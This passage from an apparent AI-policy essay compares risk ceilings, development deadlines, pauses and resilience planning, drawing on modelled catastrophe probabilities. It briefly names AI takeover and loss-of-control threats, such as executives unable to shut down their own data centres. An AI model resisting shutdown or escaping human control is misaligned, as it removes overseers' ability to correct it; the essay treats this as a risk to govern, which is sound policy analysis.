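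But nobody could check the assessors' numbers against experience. Three companies working for 30 months make 90 company-months. If each company-month carried a 1% risk, there would still be a 40% chance of getting through all 90 without a catastrophe. If each carried a 0.1% risk, the chance would be 91%. Two and a half years without a catastrophe would therefore be little evidence of whether the assessors' numbers were right or ten times too high.

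The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. A billion deaths would be a clear sign, but by then governments would have lost the power to respond. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's own data centre, would be more useful but vaguer. A government could also pressure assessors to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder to expose than cheating on a limit on computing power. The cap might also lead companies to neglect long-term alignment research, because it does little to reduce next month's risk.

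### Whether a risk ceiling and a deadline can both hold

A ceiling on risk does not limit delay, so if safety research goes badly, staying below it could slow development by years, and a rival might overtake in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government could promise to limit both risk and delay. The ceiling limits the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. Under the deadline, no AI milestone may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The 12 months represent the time a rival would need to catch up.

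In Gan's model

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e⁻ˢ

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time *S* rises by 0.69, the hazard halves. At the end of takeoff, running the final model with no safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month each.

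The hazard is therefore about 57 times the ceiling, so it must be halved about 5.8 times (log₂ 57) to reach the ceiling. Gan fits a value for the productivity of safety research, discussed below. At that value, with every chip devoted to safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months and the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months. Takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available.

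If research is only *a* times as productive as the fitted value, the promises can both hold only if

17.2 ÷ *a* ≤ 30

which requires *a* to be at least 0.57. At half the fitted productivity, the research would take more than 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. The government would have to accept more danger or more delay. Even 0.57 is optimistic, because the calculation leaves no chips for developing the AI.

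#### Learn first, then replay

Gan then looks for a plan that would work. In "learn-then-replay", a company puts all its computing power into safety research for the first 12 months and leaves its models as they are. By then it has four times as many chips. It can then follow its original full-speed path a year late, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and give the rest to safety.

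This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. It needs one more halving than the minimum because advancing to a stronger model at full pace doubles the hazard. Nobody has shown whether another plan would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value.

| Plan | Productivity (fitted value = 1) | Chance of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years |
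|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, all spare chips to safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, all spare chips to safety | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, some chips for customers | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

The 13% figure does not reflect how hard the start would be, since customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. An AI company would probably not survive that without public money.

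The low risk comes more from the plan than from the two promises. A company could keep both promises and still run at the ceiling for all 30 months, which would bring the total chance of catastrophe to 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. A government that cares about total risk would do better to cap it directly.

#### When slowing down makes things worse

A ceiling fixes the danger and lets the delay vary. Gan's simulated ceiling delays AI by 25 months at half the fitted productivity and by 52 months at a quarter, but the deadline allows only 12. Rules that fix how companies use their computing power keep the dates the same however well safety research goes, so the danger varies instead.

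If safety research achieved nothing, some of those rules would do harm, because a company that moves slowly spends more months running dangerous models. Gan's version of the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and his version of the rule about older models would raise it by 16.8. A 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would still lower the chance by 4.7 points, because the company would wait while its model was fairly safe, then use the chips it had accumulated to pass quickly through the more dangerous stages.

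That last result reverses the usual worry about an overhang, but it depends on the model's doubtful assumption that a given advance in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a week. If a rushed advance is more dangerous, as Belrose and others believe, the benefit of the early pause could disappear.

Gan also tests when a 12-month pause should begin. If safety research stays equally productive and its results keep working on later models, the best time is the start of takeoff, and the pause lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end but half of the early knowledge stops working, the best time is a little after month nine, and the risk falls to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. So in this model, choosing the wrong month adds three percentage points of risk, while not pausing adds 45 or more. If the pause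 starts late, however, the ceiling could be broken before the pause begins.

#### Where the numbers come from

All of these results depend on judgments. Gan took the 18-month takeoff, the 75% and 40% risks, the three companies and the 12-month deadline from the AI Futures Project, which had offered the risk figures only as an example. He then represented its risk cap as a 12-month pause and calculated that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard for that pause to lower the risk from 75% to 40%. This "fitted productivity" is therefore based on a guess rather than on observation.

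Some conclusions hold under different guesses. If the full-speed risk were 10% instead of 75%, the minimum productivity would still be 0.57, because Gan's ceiling would fall in proportion. If takeoff lasted 36 months, the minimum would be 0.50, though customers would then lose 43% of five years' services under learn-then-replay. The plan is much more sensitive to whether safety knowledge lasts. If half of it were lost by the end of takeoff, learn-then-replay would fail even at the fitted productivity. Greenblatt expects many current methods to stop working on superhuman models, which would be a loss of this kind.

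The model gives a practical reason to measure how well safety research works. A government that can't rule out a productivity of 0.69 has to plan for it and give up 13% of services. If it could show that productivity was at least 1, it could make the same two promises while giving up 4.1%.

### Building resilience

Resilience means preparing society to absorb damage from AI and recover from it, whatever the source and whenever it comes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among its best-known advocates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists examples such as strengthening critical infrastructure, building tools to detect AI-generated content and improving institutions' ability to respond to new threats. Most of this would be useful even if AI progress stalled, so resilience depends less on forecasts than any other policy does.

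Planning around one expected disaster can go wrong. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the British government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020. When COVID-19 arrived instead, the government hadn't prepared for people spreading a disease without showing symptoms. Britain's national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which excludes much of what people fear from AI.

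Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting from what a government must be able to do. They describe a wide range of crises, without assigning them probabilities, for each of four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. They then rate each government capability by how much it would help in each crisis, whether officials could use it in time and whether anything could replace it.

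In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. But mobilising institutions would decide the outcome in only 4% of the scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model's deployment. These results are tentative because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and did most of the rating itself.

In the invented example at the start of this section, resilience would change what happens in the 74% of cases where safety work is late, but it would not make the work finish sooner. If people could recover from about one in six of those failures, resilience would do as much good as the two-year pause. The two could also be combined.

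The one-in-six estimate may be too optimistic for the failures that matter most. In the pilot, the team judged that governments could rarely use a capability in time unless they had prepared it beforehand. Several capabilities were available without preparation in the biological and cyber crises, but the loss-of-control scenarios were harder. Some needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a government that had prepared only 11 would still fail.
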